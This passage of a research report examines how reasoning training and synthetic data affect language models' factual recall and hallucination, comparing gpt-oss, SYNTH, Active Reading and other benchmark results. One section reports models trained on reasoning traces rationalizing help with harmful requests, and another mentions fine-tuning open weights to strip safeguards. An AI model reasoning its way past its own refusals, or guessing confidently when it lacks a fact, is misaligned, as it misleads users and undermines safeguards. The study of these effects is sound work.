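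Some losses may also be temporary. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B. Scores on coding, science and instruction following often fell at first, then rose above their starting point. Qwen3-14B-Base began with 64.2% on an instruction-following test. It scored 59.8% after one pass through the data with small batches and 68.9% after eight passes with large batches. Both runs took the same number of training steps. The smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse even after long training.

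No one has shown that this recovery extends to factual recall, because Ren, Wang and colleagues used neither SimpleQA nor TriviaQA. Their closest test was HaluEval, which measures whether a model can recognise hallucinated answers. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.7% to 75.2% after one pass and was 72.8% after eight, so longer training didn't improve it further.

### Rewarding true statements in the reasoning

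If the reward causes the problem, developers could change it. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, a different group, added a reward for facts stated in the reasoning. A model splits the chain of thought into separate claims, and another checks whether Wikipedia articles on the subject support them. Apart from one point for using the right format, or minus one for the wrong format, the reward is

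- +2 if the final answer is correct
- −1 + min(n/15, 1) if it is incorrect, where n is the number of supported claims.

A wrong answer with nine supported claims therefore earns −0.4 instead of −1. This gives the model some credit for accurate reasoning that ends in an error. But the formula deducts nothing for unsupported claims, so adding nine false ones would not lower the score. It also has no separate reward for abstaining.

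They tested the method on two models with 7 billion parameters, first fine-tuning each on a small set of factual questions with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. For a model distilled from R1, accuracy rose from 1.92% to 4.56% on SimpleQA and from 34.34% to 37.37% on GPQA Diamond. For Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, whose developers had used reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 5.19% to 4.58% on SimpleQA but rose by about three points on the Chinese version. These SimpleQA figures exclude questions the model declined, so they measure precision.

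Most of the gain for the distilled model probably came from fine-tuning, since a separate run that used only supervised fine-tuning reached 4.12%. The distilled model did best on SimpleQA, at 6.16%, when the researchers rewarded supported claims and format but not correct final answers, as one would expect if rewarding answers encourages guessing. However, without the initial fine-tuning, adding the reward for supported claims to the format reward lowered the score from 2.36% to 1.55%. KnowRL shows that developers can reward factual reasoning, but its scores are too low and its results too inconsistent to show that doing so reliably reduces hallucination.

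### How far the two causes can be separated

Distilled models are poor evidence for either explanation, because the reasoning traces they are trained on are synthetic. When a distilled model abstains less, the cause could be the reasoning, the teacher's confident style or facts in the traces that the student doesn't know.

Reinforcement learning on existing problems better separates the effect of reasoning training from that of synthetic data. Shi and colleagues trained models on competition problems, and Yin and colleagues trained one on GSM8K. These models received no solutions from a teacher, yet they abstained less often after training. They did learn from their own attempts, which are literally synthetic text, but no other model supplied the facts or the style. Reasoning training can therefore reduce abstention without a synthetic corpus.

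However, reasoning training can't explain the whole factual loss. Phi-4's experimental models already did worse on TriviaQA after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The reasoning tasks in their synthetic text may still have displaced facts.

Ren, Wang and colleagues come closest to varying the author and the reasoning separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with different solutions.

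| Solutions used for fine-tuning | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| Model-written, with reasoning traces | 95.1% | 63.3% | 72.8% |
| Model-written, without the traces | 82.4% | 48.3% | 70.9% |
| Human-written | 74.8% | 38.4% | 62.7% |

Training on model-written solutions gave better results on all three tests than training on human-written ones, but the human solutions were short and often skipped steps, so the comparison doesn't separate authorship from quality. The two model-written sets have the same author and the same final solutions, but only one includes the reasoning traces. Keeping the traces did no harm on HaluEval, but it weakened refusals of harmful requests much more than training without them did. The model rationalized helping, for instance by citing educational purposes, in 67.3% of responses after training with traces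 and 31.0% after training without them, up from 6.3% before training. Ren, Wang and colleagues suggest that long traces teach a model to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own reasons to refuse. Something similar may happen when a model lacks a fact, but they didn't test that. SYNTH's developers also ran a comparison without reasoning traces, in pretraining.

The two causes can also act together. A pretraining mixture with fewer facts lowers the share of correct answers, and training that discourages abstention raises the conditional hallucination rate.

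The usual way of selecting data for distillation makes it even harder to separate the effects of synthetic data from those of reasoning training. Ren, Wang and colleagues generated several solutions to each problem and kept only those with the correct answer. This is a sensible way to remove bad mathematics, but it also means that every hard problem in the training set ends with an answer, never with "I don't know". Training on this synthetic data teaches a model to always give an answer, the same habit that the rival explanation attributes to reasoning training.

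## The dispute over OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Both did well on mathematics and science tests but badly on short factual questions, much as phi-4 had. OpenAI published the scores but few details of the training data, so outsiders have had to infer the cause from the scores.

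### The scores and OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the two models with o4-mini, whose weights OpenAI has not released. The table shows results at the highest reasoning setting. The models could use tools on AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, but had no web access on SimpleQA or PersonQA. The abstentions and conditional rates are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

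| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.9% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1% | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| MMLU | 90.0% | 85.3% | 93.0% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| SimpleQA, abstained | 5.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| SimpleQA, conditional hallucination rate | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| PersonQA, correct | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
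| PersonQA, wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| PersonQA, abstained | 21.1% | 31.3% | 28.3% |
| PersonQA, conditional hallucination rate | 70% | 63% | 56% |

On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b abstained slightly more often than o4-mini, so its extra errors come entirely from knowing fewer answers. On PersonQA, however, it answered 49% of the questions wrongly, 13 points more than o4-mini, mostly because it guessed more often. If it had guessed only as often as o4-mini when it lacked the right answer, it would have answered 39% wrongly. About 10 of the 13 points therefore come from more frequent guessing and 3 from knowing fewer answers.

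The PersonQA comparison is shaky, though, because OpenAI has published two different error shares for o4-mini. The April 2025 system card for o4-mini gave 48%, while the gpt-oss card gives 36%, even though both report almost the same accuracy for the model. By the older figure, gpt-oss-120b makes about as many errors as o4-mini and guesses slightly less often.

OpenAI writes that it expected these results because smaller models know less about the world than larger frontier models and tend to hallucinate more. But it has not disclosed o4-mini's size, so outsiders cannot check how much smaller the gpt-oss models are. OpenAI also writes that browsing the web usually reduces hallucinations.

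OpenAI says only that it pretrained the models on trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on STEM, coding and general knowledge, that it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, and that the models' knowledge ends in June 2024. This description neither mentions synthetic data nor rules it out, and it is the same in the web version of the model card as in OpenAI's original PDF.

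### The "Phi-5" argument

Goedecke, in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, argues that OpenAI probably trained the models in the same way as Microsoft's Phi series. He works on AI at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but says that he has no inside knowledge and relied on public information. His argument has three premises:

1. The gpt-oss models do very well on some benchmarks and strangely badly on others, such as SimpleQA. They know a lot about science but little about popular culture. Phi models also had impressive scores and disappointed people in practice.
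2. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the development of Phi, left Microsoft for OpenAI at the end of 2024.
3. Training on synthetic or tightly controlled data makes a model safer to release with open weights.

The benchmark scores are documented, but Bubeck's involvement in gpt-oss, OpenAI's motive and the conclusion about its data are guesses. Goedecke says he would bet on Bubeck's involvement.

The scores resemble phi-4's less closely than they first appear. Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA partly because its developers had trained it to decline questions, whereas the gpt-oss models attempted at least 95% of them. Goedecke's description of the Phi models as trained exclusively on synthetic data is roughly true of phi-1.5, but the released phi-4 was also trained on web pages and recalled trivia almost as well as phi-3-medium. So even if OpenAI had copied phi-4's training method exactly, we shouldn't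 expect a large loss of recall.

Bubeck's move shows that OpenAI had someone who knew how to build such a model. It doesn't show what he worked on there.

The safety premise is stronger. A developer can correct a closed model after release, but it can't recall open weights, and people will try to fine-tune them to remove the safeguards. Goedecke believes the main reason people fine-tune small models is erotic role-play. A developer that generates its own training text can include as many refusals as it likes and leave out offensive material. He also believes OpenAI had a commercial motive, which was to beat Chinese open models on benchmarks without causing a scandal. Its business didn't depend on its own open models being useful, he argues, because it earns its money from closed ones.

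OpenAI was worried about fine-tuning. Before the release, it trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests and gave it further training in biology and cybersecurity, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high capability. But a developer can also control its data by filtering human-written text, the only method OpenAI describes. A collection of human-written science papers would contain as little about films and television as generated textbooks would. Goedecke first bets on a "heavily filtered or synthetic dataset" and later settles on synthetic data.

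### Ignorance of their own ignorance

One early user of both models complained that they had little knowledge of the world and failed to detect the gaps in it. When this user asked who Zvi Mowshowitz was, gpt-oss-120b described a board-game reviewer with a doctorate from the University of Texas. Mowshowitz is actually a blogger and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B got the outline right but invented some of the details. Phi-4 had produced a similar invented biography.

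The complaint is that the models recall few facts and rarely abstain when they don't know the answer. The SimpleQA results support both claims, but o4-mini abstained even less often than either gpt-oss model.

The user also found that the models often produced gibberish, or text in the style of ChatGPT, when given an ordinary document without chat formatting. This could be because the models had seen little web text in training or, as the user suspected, because post-training had damaged what they learned from it. Comparing the models before and after post-training would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI's model card gives scores only for the finished models.

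### Size, filtering and reasoning training

Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which many of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these blocks. In each layer, gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of its 128 experts for a given token, and gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of its 32.

| | Total parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion |
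| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |

Li found that a model's total parameter count predicted factual recall better than its active parameter count, which largely determines how much computation each token requires. The two gpt-oss models fit that finding. The larger one has 1.4 times as many active parameters as the smaller one and 5.6 times as many in total, and it answered 2.5 times as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

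More reasoning makes up for a model's smaller size in mathematics, but much less so in science. On AIME 2025 without tools, the larger model led by 13.3 percentage points at the lowest reasoning setting and by only 0.8 at the highest. On GPQA Diamond, its lead shrank from 10.3 points to 8.6. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weaker GPQA results to its size. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the smaller model's training took just over a tenth of the computing time and may have used fewer tokens.

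The gpt-oss models' factual recall is not unusually low for their size compared with other developers' models. Huang and colleagues measured 10.6% on SimpleQA for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, well below gpt-oss-120b's 16.8%. The F-score of gpt-oss-20b works out at 6.8, between the 5.4 of Qwen 2.5 14B and the 7.6 of phi-3-medium, both of which have about two thirds as many parameters. The gpt-oss scores look strange mainly beside the same models' results in mathematics, where newer training methods have let small models catch up with large ones. The comparison with other developers' models weakens Goedecke's first premise, since a low SimpleQA score needs no special explanation if other models of similar size also score low.

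The filtering OpenAI describes is an unlikely cause of the factual weakness. To remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o, which still answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Removing such material also shouldn't reduce a model's knowledge of television programmes. The stated focus on STEM and coding is a more likely cause, because it may have left less room for other subjects.

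OpenAI also trained the gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning similar to o3's, on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. This kind of training can make models less likely to decline to answer, so it could explain why the gpt-oss models guess so often. It does not explain well why they give fewer correct answers than o4-mini, which was also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

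### Independent measurements

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, at first saw "no particular areas of weakness" in either gpt-oss model. Its *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025), published the day after the release, ranked gpt-oss-120b between o3-mini and o4-mini on a combined index of reasoning, coding and other tests. Three months later, Jackson and colleagues at the company published AA-Omniscience, in which they singled out gpt-oss-120b as a model that scored well on the combined index but hallucinated too much for work that depends on facts.

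They had an automated system write the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining answers,

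hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

This hallucination rate is the conditional rate, not OpenAI's error share. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, enough to have placed fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

In *Which AI Models Answer Most Accurately, and Which Hallucinate Most?*, Ahmad (2025) reported Artificial Analysis's figures for both gpt-oss models as of December 1, 2025. His article is a second-hand source, but its hallucination rates for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4 match those in the original paper. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

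| | Total parameters | Correct | Hallucination rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 15% | 93% | 79% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 13% | 86% | 75% |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 49 billion | 16% | 76% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 20% | 90% | 72% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 22% | 90% | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 29% | 83% | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | 16% | 26% | 22% |

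By these figures, gpt-oss-120b answered about 1,200 of 6,000 questions correctly and 4,320 wrongly. It gave a partly correct answer or abstained on only about 480, even though it was prompted to abstain unless it was confident.

Both models again showed about as much knowledge as expected for their size. gpt-oss-20b slightly outscored a model with 50% more parameters, and gpt-oss-120b came within 2 points of one twice as large. Their hallucination rates are high, but Qwen3 235B, the model the early user preferred, has nearly the same rate as gpt-oss-120b. The benchmark therefore supports the complaint that the gpt-oss models don't recognise the limits of their knowledge, but it doesn't suggest that they are unusual in this.

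AA-Omniscience can't settle the dispute about popular culture because it has no questions on films, sport or television. A model trained mostly on technical text could score fairly well on it and still know very little about entertainment.

A fair test of Goedecke's conclusion would compare two models that differ only in their share of synthetic training text, with the same total and active parameters, number of training tokens, post-training, prompt and reasoning effort. Qwen3 235B differs from gpt-oss-120b in size and probably in most of these other respects. Its developers may also have used synthetic data, so equal scores wouldn't show that such data is harmless. Since the gpt-oss weights are public, outsiders could at least test how well the models recall science and popular culture compared with other models of their size. If they did worse only on popular culture, that would suggest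 their training text contained too little about it, but wouldn't show whether people or models wrote that text.

### Figures from 2026

As of September 2026, gpt-oss-120b scored −49 on the index and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored −10, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*. GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. gpt-oss-120b had also lost its advantage in reasoning. In November, Artificial Analysis gave it 4 points on a newer, harder version of the combined index, equal to the median for open-weight models with 40 to 150 billion parameters.

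A model can have a high index score and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its index of 43 implies that it answered about 24% wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 73%, not far below gpt-oss-120b's. It made fewer errors than gpt-oss-120b mostly because it knew more than three times as many answers.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out the questions that had become too easy, and its scores aren't comparable with the −49 for gpt-oss-120b. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an index of 54 and had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more of them correctly, at 68%, but its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Another Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination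 rate, at 4%.

Small models can also have low hallucination rates, contrary to OpenAI's suggestion that they tend to hallucinate more. The lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in September 2026, before the questions changed, was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, judging by its name. A model can reach a rate this low by declining to answer almost every question it would otherwise get wrong, and perhaps many it would get right.

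## Synthetic data that keeps or improves factual accuracy

Outsiders don't know what text OpenAI used to train its gpt-oss models, so those models can't be used to determine whether synthetic data has to make a model less factual. Other developers have described their synthetic text in detail and tested what models learned from it. Some of these models recalled far more facts after training on it, so synthetic data doesn't always reduce recall as it did in the phi-4 experiments. The effect depends on which facts the generated text contains, how it presents them, and whether it includes any examples of a model declining to answer.

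### Studying a document in many ways

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies suggested that a model must read a fact in several wordings before it can answer questions about it. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on real documents. In their method, a model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as paraphrasing it, quizzing itself or putting the events on a timeline. It then carries out each proposal separately, and the results become training text. In a second version, they also name the coming test in the prompt, such as a trivia competition, and have the model imagine likely questions first.

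They took 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose sources include a Wikipedia article and trained Llama 3.1 8B on those articles in various forms. Each way of generating text produced about 4 billion words, and a tenth of the training mixture was ordinary web text. They repeated the experiment with company filings from FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row is for the model without this training, given the right documents in the prompt.

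| Training text | SimpleQA questions | FinanceBench, finding information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, test named | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| None, documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

Training with Active Reading led to 66% correct answers on SimpleQA, about four times the 16% from training on repeated human-written articles. Lin and colleagues didn't count abstentions, so the exact error rates are unknown, but the rate with Active Reading can be at most 34%, compared with up to 84% with repetition.

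The test was easier because the researchers trained the model only on documents they knew to be relevant. Active Reading also matched the last row on SimpleQA partly because the 8-billion-parameter model is poor at answering questions from documents in its prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model given the documents in its prompt answered 90.6% of the same questions.

Lin and colleagues tested whether Active Reading worked better because its text included more of the answers. They had a larger model check the generated text for the answers to 100 questions. Question-answer pairs contained slightly more of them than Active Reading text did, yet the student model learned less from the pairs. The texts differed more in how repetitive they were. Paraphrases and question-answer pairs about one document shared many word sequences, and adding more of them soon stopped helping, while Active Reading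 scores kept rising up to 4 billion words.

This is good evidence that a fact can be in the training text and still be hard to recall. It doesn't show that variety alone explains the gain, because the methods also have the model do different things with the facts. Naming the test made the generated text more varied in the SimpleQA experiment, but it lowered the score on FinanceBench.

The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter students each scored higher when trained on text from a model of their own size. The smaller student scored 66.3% with text from an 8-billion-parameter generator and 62.3% with text from a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger student scored 71.5% with text from the smaller generator and 77.1% with text from the larger one. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn best from text close to what it already understands, which is similar to what Setlur and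 colleagues had found in mathematics.

### From a few thousand articles to all of Wikipedia

The articles behind the SimpleQA questions are only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added other articles, enlarging the set to 4 and then 16 times its original size, the SimpleQA score fell substantially, even though the set still included the relevant articles. Broader coverage therefore lowers accuracy on these questions, at least with ordinary fine-tuning.

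Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, by a factor of 30 and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text removed most of the problem. Every run included 5,000 training steps on the relevant articles, but adding other material reduced their share of the mixture from 80% to 2.5%. As the share fell, the score dropped at first and then recovered. One of the weaker models trained at an intermediate share answered "geoffrey hinton" when asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Hinton won it in a different year, and the source article mentions him.

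Ordinary web text helped the model learn facts from the synthetic text, but Lin and colleagues don't know why. The web text may restore a general ability that the high learning rate had damaged, or it may make the model better at absorbing new facts. Either effect would be a reason to keep web text in the training mixture, in addition to the facts it contains.

For the full-scale run, they generated 1 trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles, or about 170,000 tokens per article. They then created WikiExpert by training Llama 3.1 8B further on equal amounts of this text and ordinary pretraining text. This training used 8 trillion tokens in all, counting repeats.

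| | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
| WikiExpert 8B | 23.5 | 31.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.1 | 33.2 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.1 | 41.5 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 24.9 | 40.0 | 82.9 |

WikiExpert gained 4.2 points on TriviaQA from a mixture that was half synthetic, while the phi-4 developers' synthetic-only model scored 14.8 points lower than phi-3-medium. Lin and colleagues point out that the Phi developers weren't trying to teach knowledge. WikiExpert's developers did have that aim, and they generated text about every article in an encyclopedia instead of reasoning exercises.

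The SimpleQA gain is probably larger than the general gain in knowledge. About 80% of SimpleQA's questions have a Wikipedia source, and WikiExpert stayed well behind the largest models on the two other tests. Lin and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on 8 trillion tokens without the synthetic text, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. The experiment with a few thousand articles, in which repetition did badly, is better evidence for the method.

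### Rephrasing in general pretraining

Some developers use the same idea when they pretrain general models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), Moonshot rephrased knowledge-rich text at most twice, so that the model was trained on different wordings of a fact instead of repeatedly on the same sentences. According to the post, this led to impressive results on SimpleQA.

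The published model answered 31.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly, the second-highest of the seven scores on its Hugging Face page, *Kimi K2 Base*. A model can therefore train on rephrased text and still recall many obscure facts, but Kimi K2's size probably explains much of its score. The model has more than eight times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and Li found that recall rises with total parameter count.

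BeyondWeb, a larger rephrasing project from the data curation company DatologyAI, turned selected web pages into question-answer pairs, teaching texts and denser summaries. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) compares it with other synthetic datasets and with web pages alone. The synthetic datasets, including BeyondWeb, were tested in mixtures of 40% synthetic text and 60% ordinary web pages. After training on 180 billion tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.7% with BeyondWeb and 56.6% with web pages alone. The BeyondWeb model had matched the web-only model's final score after 23 billion tokens.

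BeyondWeb is often a useful example of good synthetic data, but its evaluation barely tests recall. All the scores come from 14 benchmarks on which the model picks the likeliest of several given answers. The closest to a factual test is SciQ, a science quiz, on which a 1-billion-parameter model improved from 82.8% to 93.0%. But Wang and colleagues found that models do well on SciQ partly by recognising the right option. BeyondWeb's developers also started from better pages than those used for the web-only model, so some of the gain may come from the pages rather than the rephrasing.

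They also found that simple summaries of web pages did about as well as Cosmopedia, which a larger model had written from prompts on set topics. Using a rephrasing model with more than 3 billion parameters brought little further benefit. Both results suggest that a generator can produce useful text without knowing much, provided that its source contains the facts.

### SYNTH's passages and refusals

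SYNTH's developers counted how often a model declined to answer, which none of the projects above did, and they designed their corpus to teach models to decline. Models generated the corpus from Wikipedia articles, and according to *It's All Training*, it replaces both pretraining and post-training.

The developers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write several thousand examples, then fine-tuned two smaller models on them, one to write queries and one to answer them. The query model writes about 100 varied queries for each passage. The answer model receives each query with its passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. It writes a reasoning trace and an answer, which the student later learns to reproduce.

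In the part of the corpus meant for memorization, the student sees the query and the answer but not the passage. This is the situation that worried Schulman and Gao, and SYNTH's developers saw the same danger of teaching a model always to answer. They therefore set 20% of the queries aside for other outcomes:

- 10% have a negative result, meaning that the query shouldn't get the answer it asks for
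- 5% are absurd
- 5% are ambiguous.

The right response to these is a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. Another part of the corpus does supply passages, up to ten, and teaches the model to cite them.

The reasoning traces also include symbols that mark a claim as certain or uncertain, and the larger models learned to use them with some success. In the largest model, 50% of the claims in an answer had support in Wikipedia when the trace contained more signs of certainty than uncertainty, compared with 41% when it contained more signs of uncertainty. The symbols did not predict accuracy in the smallest model, which has 56 million parameters.

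### Testing the models on known subjects

To measure factual accuracy, the developers chose 500 subjects from SYNTH's source articles and asked each model what it knew about them. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the answers into separate claims and compared each with the Wikipedia article. Let S, C and I be the numbers of claims that the article supports, contradicts or doesn't settle. The two main measures are

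precision = S / (S + C)

supported share = S / (S + C + I),

with the supported share averaged over subjects. The table gives some of the results in percent. Its first three columns pool all the claims, so the supported column differs slightly from the average in the last one.

| | Supported | Contradicted | Unsettled | Precision | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31.1 | 16.3 | 52.6 | 65.7 | 31.6 |
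| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 27.3 | 8.0 | 64.7 | 77.4 | 29.5 |
| SYNTH, 600M | 42.1 | 11.0 | 47.0 | 79.3 | 41.7 |
| OLMoE, 7B | 33.1 | 7.0 | 59.9 | 82.6 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16B | 36.9 | 7.6 | 55.5 | 82.9 | 38.3 |
| SYNTH, 13B | 46.0 | 10.3 | 43.6 | 81.7 | 46.3 |

The last three are mixture-of-experts models. The SYNTH model with 600 million parameters did better on both measures than Phi-4-mini, a later Phi model with six times as many parameters. The SYNTH model trained on 158 billion tokens, compared with about 5 trillion for Phi-4-mini. A purely synthetic corpus can evidently teach a small model a lot about the subjects it covers.

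The developers overstate their results in claiming that their models lead on both measures in every size class. Both mixture-of-experts rivals have higher precision than theirs, but only by about a point, which is within the margins of error, so they are tied on precision. SYNTH's 600-million-parameter model also made proportionally more false claims than Phi-4-mini, 11.0% compared with 8.0%. Its precision is higher only because it made so many more supported claims.

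A bigger problem is that the test's subjects and reference facts both come from SYNTH's own source articles. When a web-trained model states a true fact that isn't in the article, the fact doesn't count as supported, so the model's supported share falls. The SYNTH models learned from those articles and so tend to repeat what is in them. The result shows that they remember their sources fairly well, but not that they are more factual than other models.

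The models' recall is poor in general, partly because they are small and the choice of articles was narrow. The 600-million-parameter model correctly answered 1.9% of SimpleQA questions and 24.0% of TriviaQA questions.

### Subjects outside the training articles

A fairer test used 600 other Wikipedia articles that SYNTH's developers had kept out of the source collection. The developers matched these to the original subjects by popularity and by the share that were people, and compared their 13-billion-parameter model with OLMoE. Both models use about 1 billion parameters per token. Precision here excludes answers in which a model abstained.

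| | SYNTH, abstained | SYNTH, precision | OLMoE, abstained | OLMoE, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects in SYNTH's source articles | 20% | 82% | 1% | 83% |
| Other subjects | 67% | 62% | 7% | 81% |
| Other subjects never named in SYNTH | 74% | 55% | 12% | 78% |

The SYNTH model abstained much more on unfamiliar subjects, and more still when the subjects' names never appeared in its training text. Its abstentions clearly depend at least partly on what that text covered. A synthetic corpus therefore doesn't have to produce a model that, like the phi-4 developers' pretrained model, answers everything.

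But when the SYNTH model did answer, it was less reliable than OLMoE. More than a third of its checkable claims about unfamiliar subjects were false. It also declined to describe a fifth of the subjects it was trained on. OLMoE's low abstention rate isn't obviously a fault, since its web training data covered many of the same subjects and its precision was still 81%.

Counting claims makes the exchange clearer. In the answers where they didn't abstain, the models produced these totals for the 600 subjects outside SYNTH's sources:

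| | Subjects attempted | Supported claims | Contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 13B | 199 | 960 | 596 |
| OLMoE | 557 | 10,581 | 2,459 |

SYNTH's model made about a quarter as many false claims as OLMoE, but less than a tenth as many supported ones. It therefore hallucinates less when measured by the total number of false claims, but more when measured by the share of checkable claims that are false.

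The comparison also can't show that the 20% of special queries caused the abstentions. The developers didn't train a model without them, and OLMoE differs in training text, post-training and total size. The obvious control would be a SYNTH model trained only on queries with confident answers.

### Repeating Wikipedia and removing the reasoning

The developers trained several controlled versions of the 600-million-parameter model. They trained one on English Wikipedia for about 17 passes, then briefly post-trained it to answer questions. It had the same architecture and number of training steps as the SYNTH model. It averaged 10.2% on eight tests without answer options, compared with 24.3% for the SYNTH model, although SYNTH's source text came from a small part of Wikipedia.

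This agrees with Lin and colleagues' result that models learn more from rewritten text than from repeated text, but the evidence is less clear. The SYNTH model had practice at answering throughout training, using material written by larger models. The Wikipedia model had only about 100 million tokens of such practice and scored no better than chance on MMLU, so it may never have learned to use the facts it had.

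Another version was trained on the same SYNTH queries and answers, but without the reasoning traces. The table gives its scores on the recall tests, on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on NuclearQA, which covers nuclear science.

| | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| PopQA | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA | 24.0% | 25.3% |
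| WikiFact | 14.3% | 10.9% |
| SimpleQA | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 42.6% | 33.5% |
| NuclearQA | 45.0% | 35.0% |

Removing the reasoning traces lowered the TruthfulQA score by 9.1 points but the average of the five recall tests by only 0.5, so the reasoning did no visible harm to recall and may have helped the model resist misconceptions. Shi and colleagues saw their models abstain less, but those models were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers, while SYNTH's models only learned to imitate text, so the two results don't conflict. Each version was trained only once, and the scores count correct answers without separating errors from abstentions.

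### Teaching a model to say that the manual doesn't help

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025), a small study of customer support, includes the comparison that SYNTH lacks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to answer questions about a Samsung television using its manual. A retrieval system supplied the relevant passage, so the model had little need to remember facts.

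One training set used 534 questions that people had written, with answers by Llama. For the others, a model wrote both the questions and the answers, 416 pairs in all, from the same sections of the manual. GPT-4o corrected the answers in every set in the table below. Because models wrote all the answers, the study does not compare human answers with synthetic ones. The sets differed only in where the questions came from and, in one set, which model wrote the answers.

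To make a further version, Lewis and colleagues copied 100 of the synthetic questions, replaced each passage with an unrelated one and had Llama respond. Its responses were specific refusals, such as an apology that the section had no information about selecting Dynamic mode. The table shows the share of claims that the manual supported in answers to 50 questions, and how three people rated 100 answers. Appropriate refusals count as good answers.

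| Fine-tuning data | Supported claims | Answers with hallucinations | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 13 | 75 |
| Human-written questions | 89.7% | 13 | 70 |
| Synthetic, from GPT-4o | 91.2% | 9 | 78 |
| Synthetic, from Llama | 92.1% | 7 | 82 |
| Synthetic, from Llama, with refusals | 94.6% | 6 | 91 |

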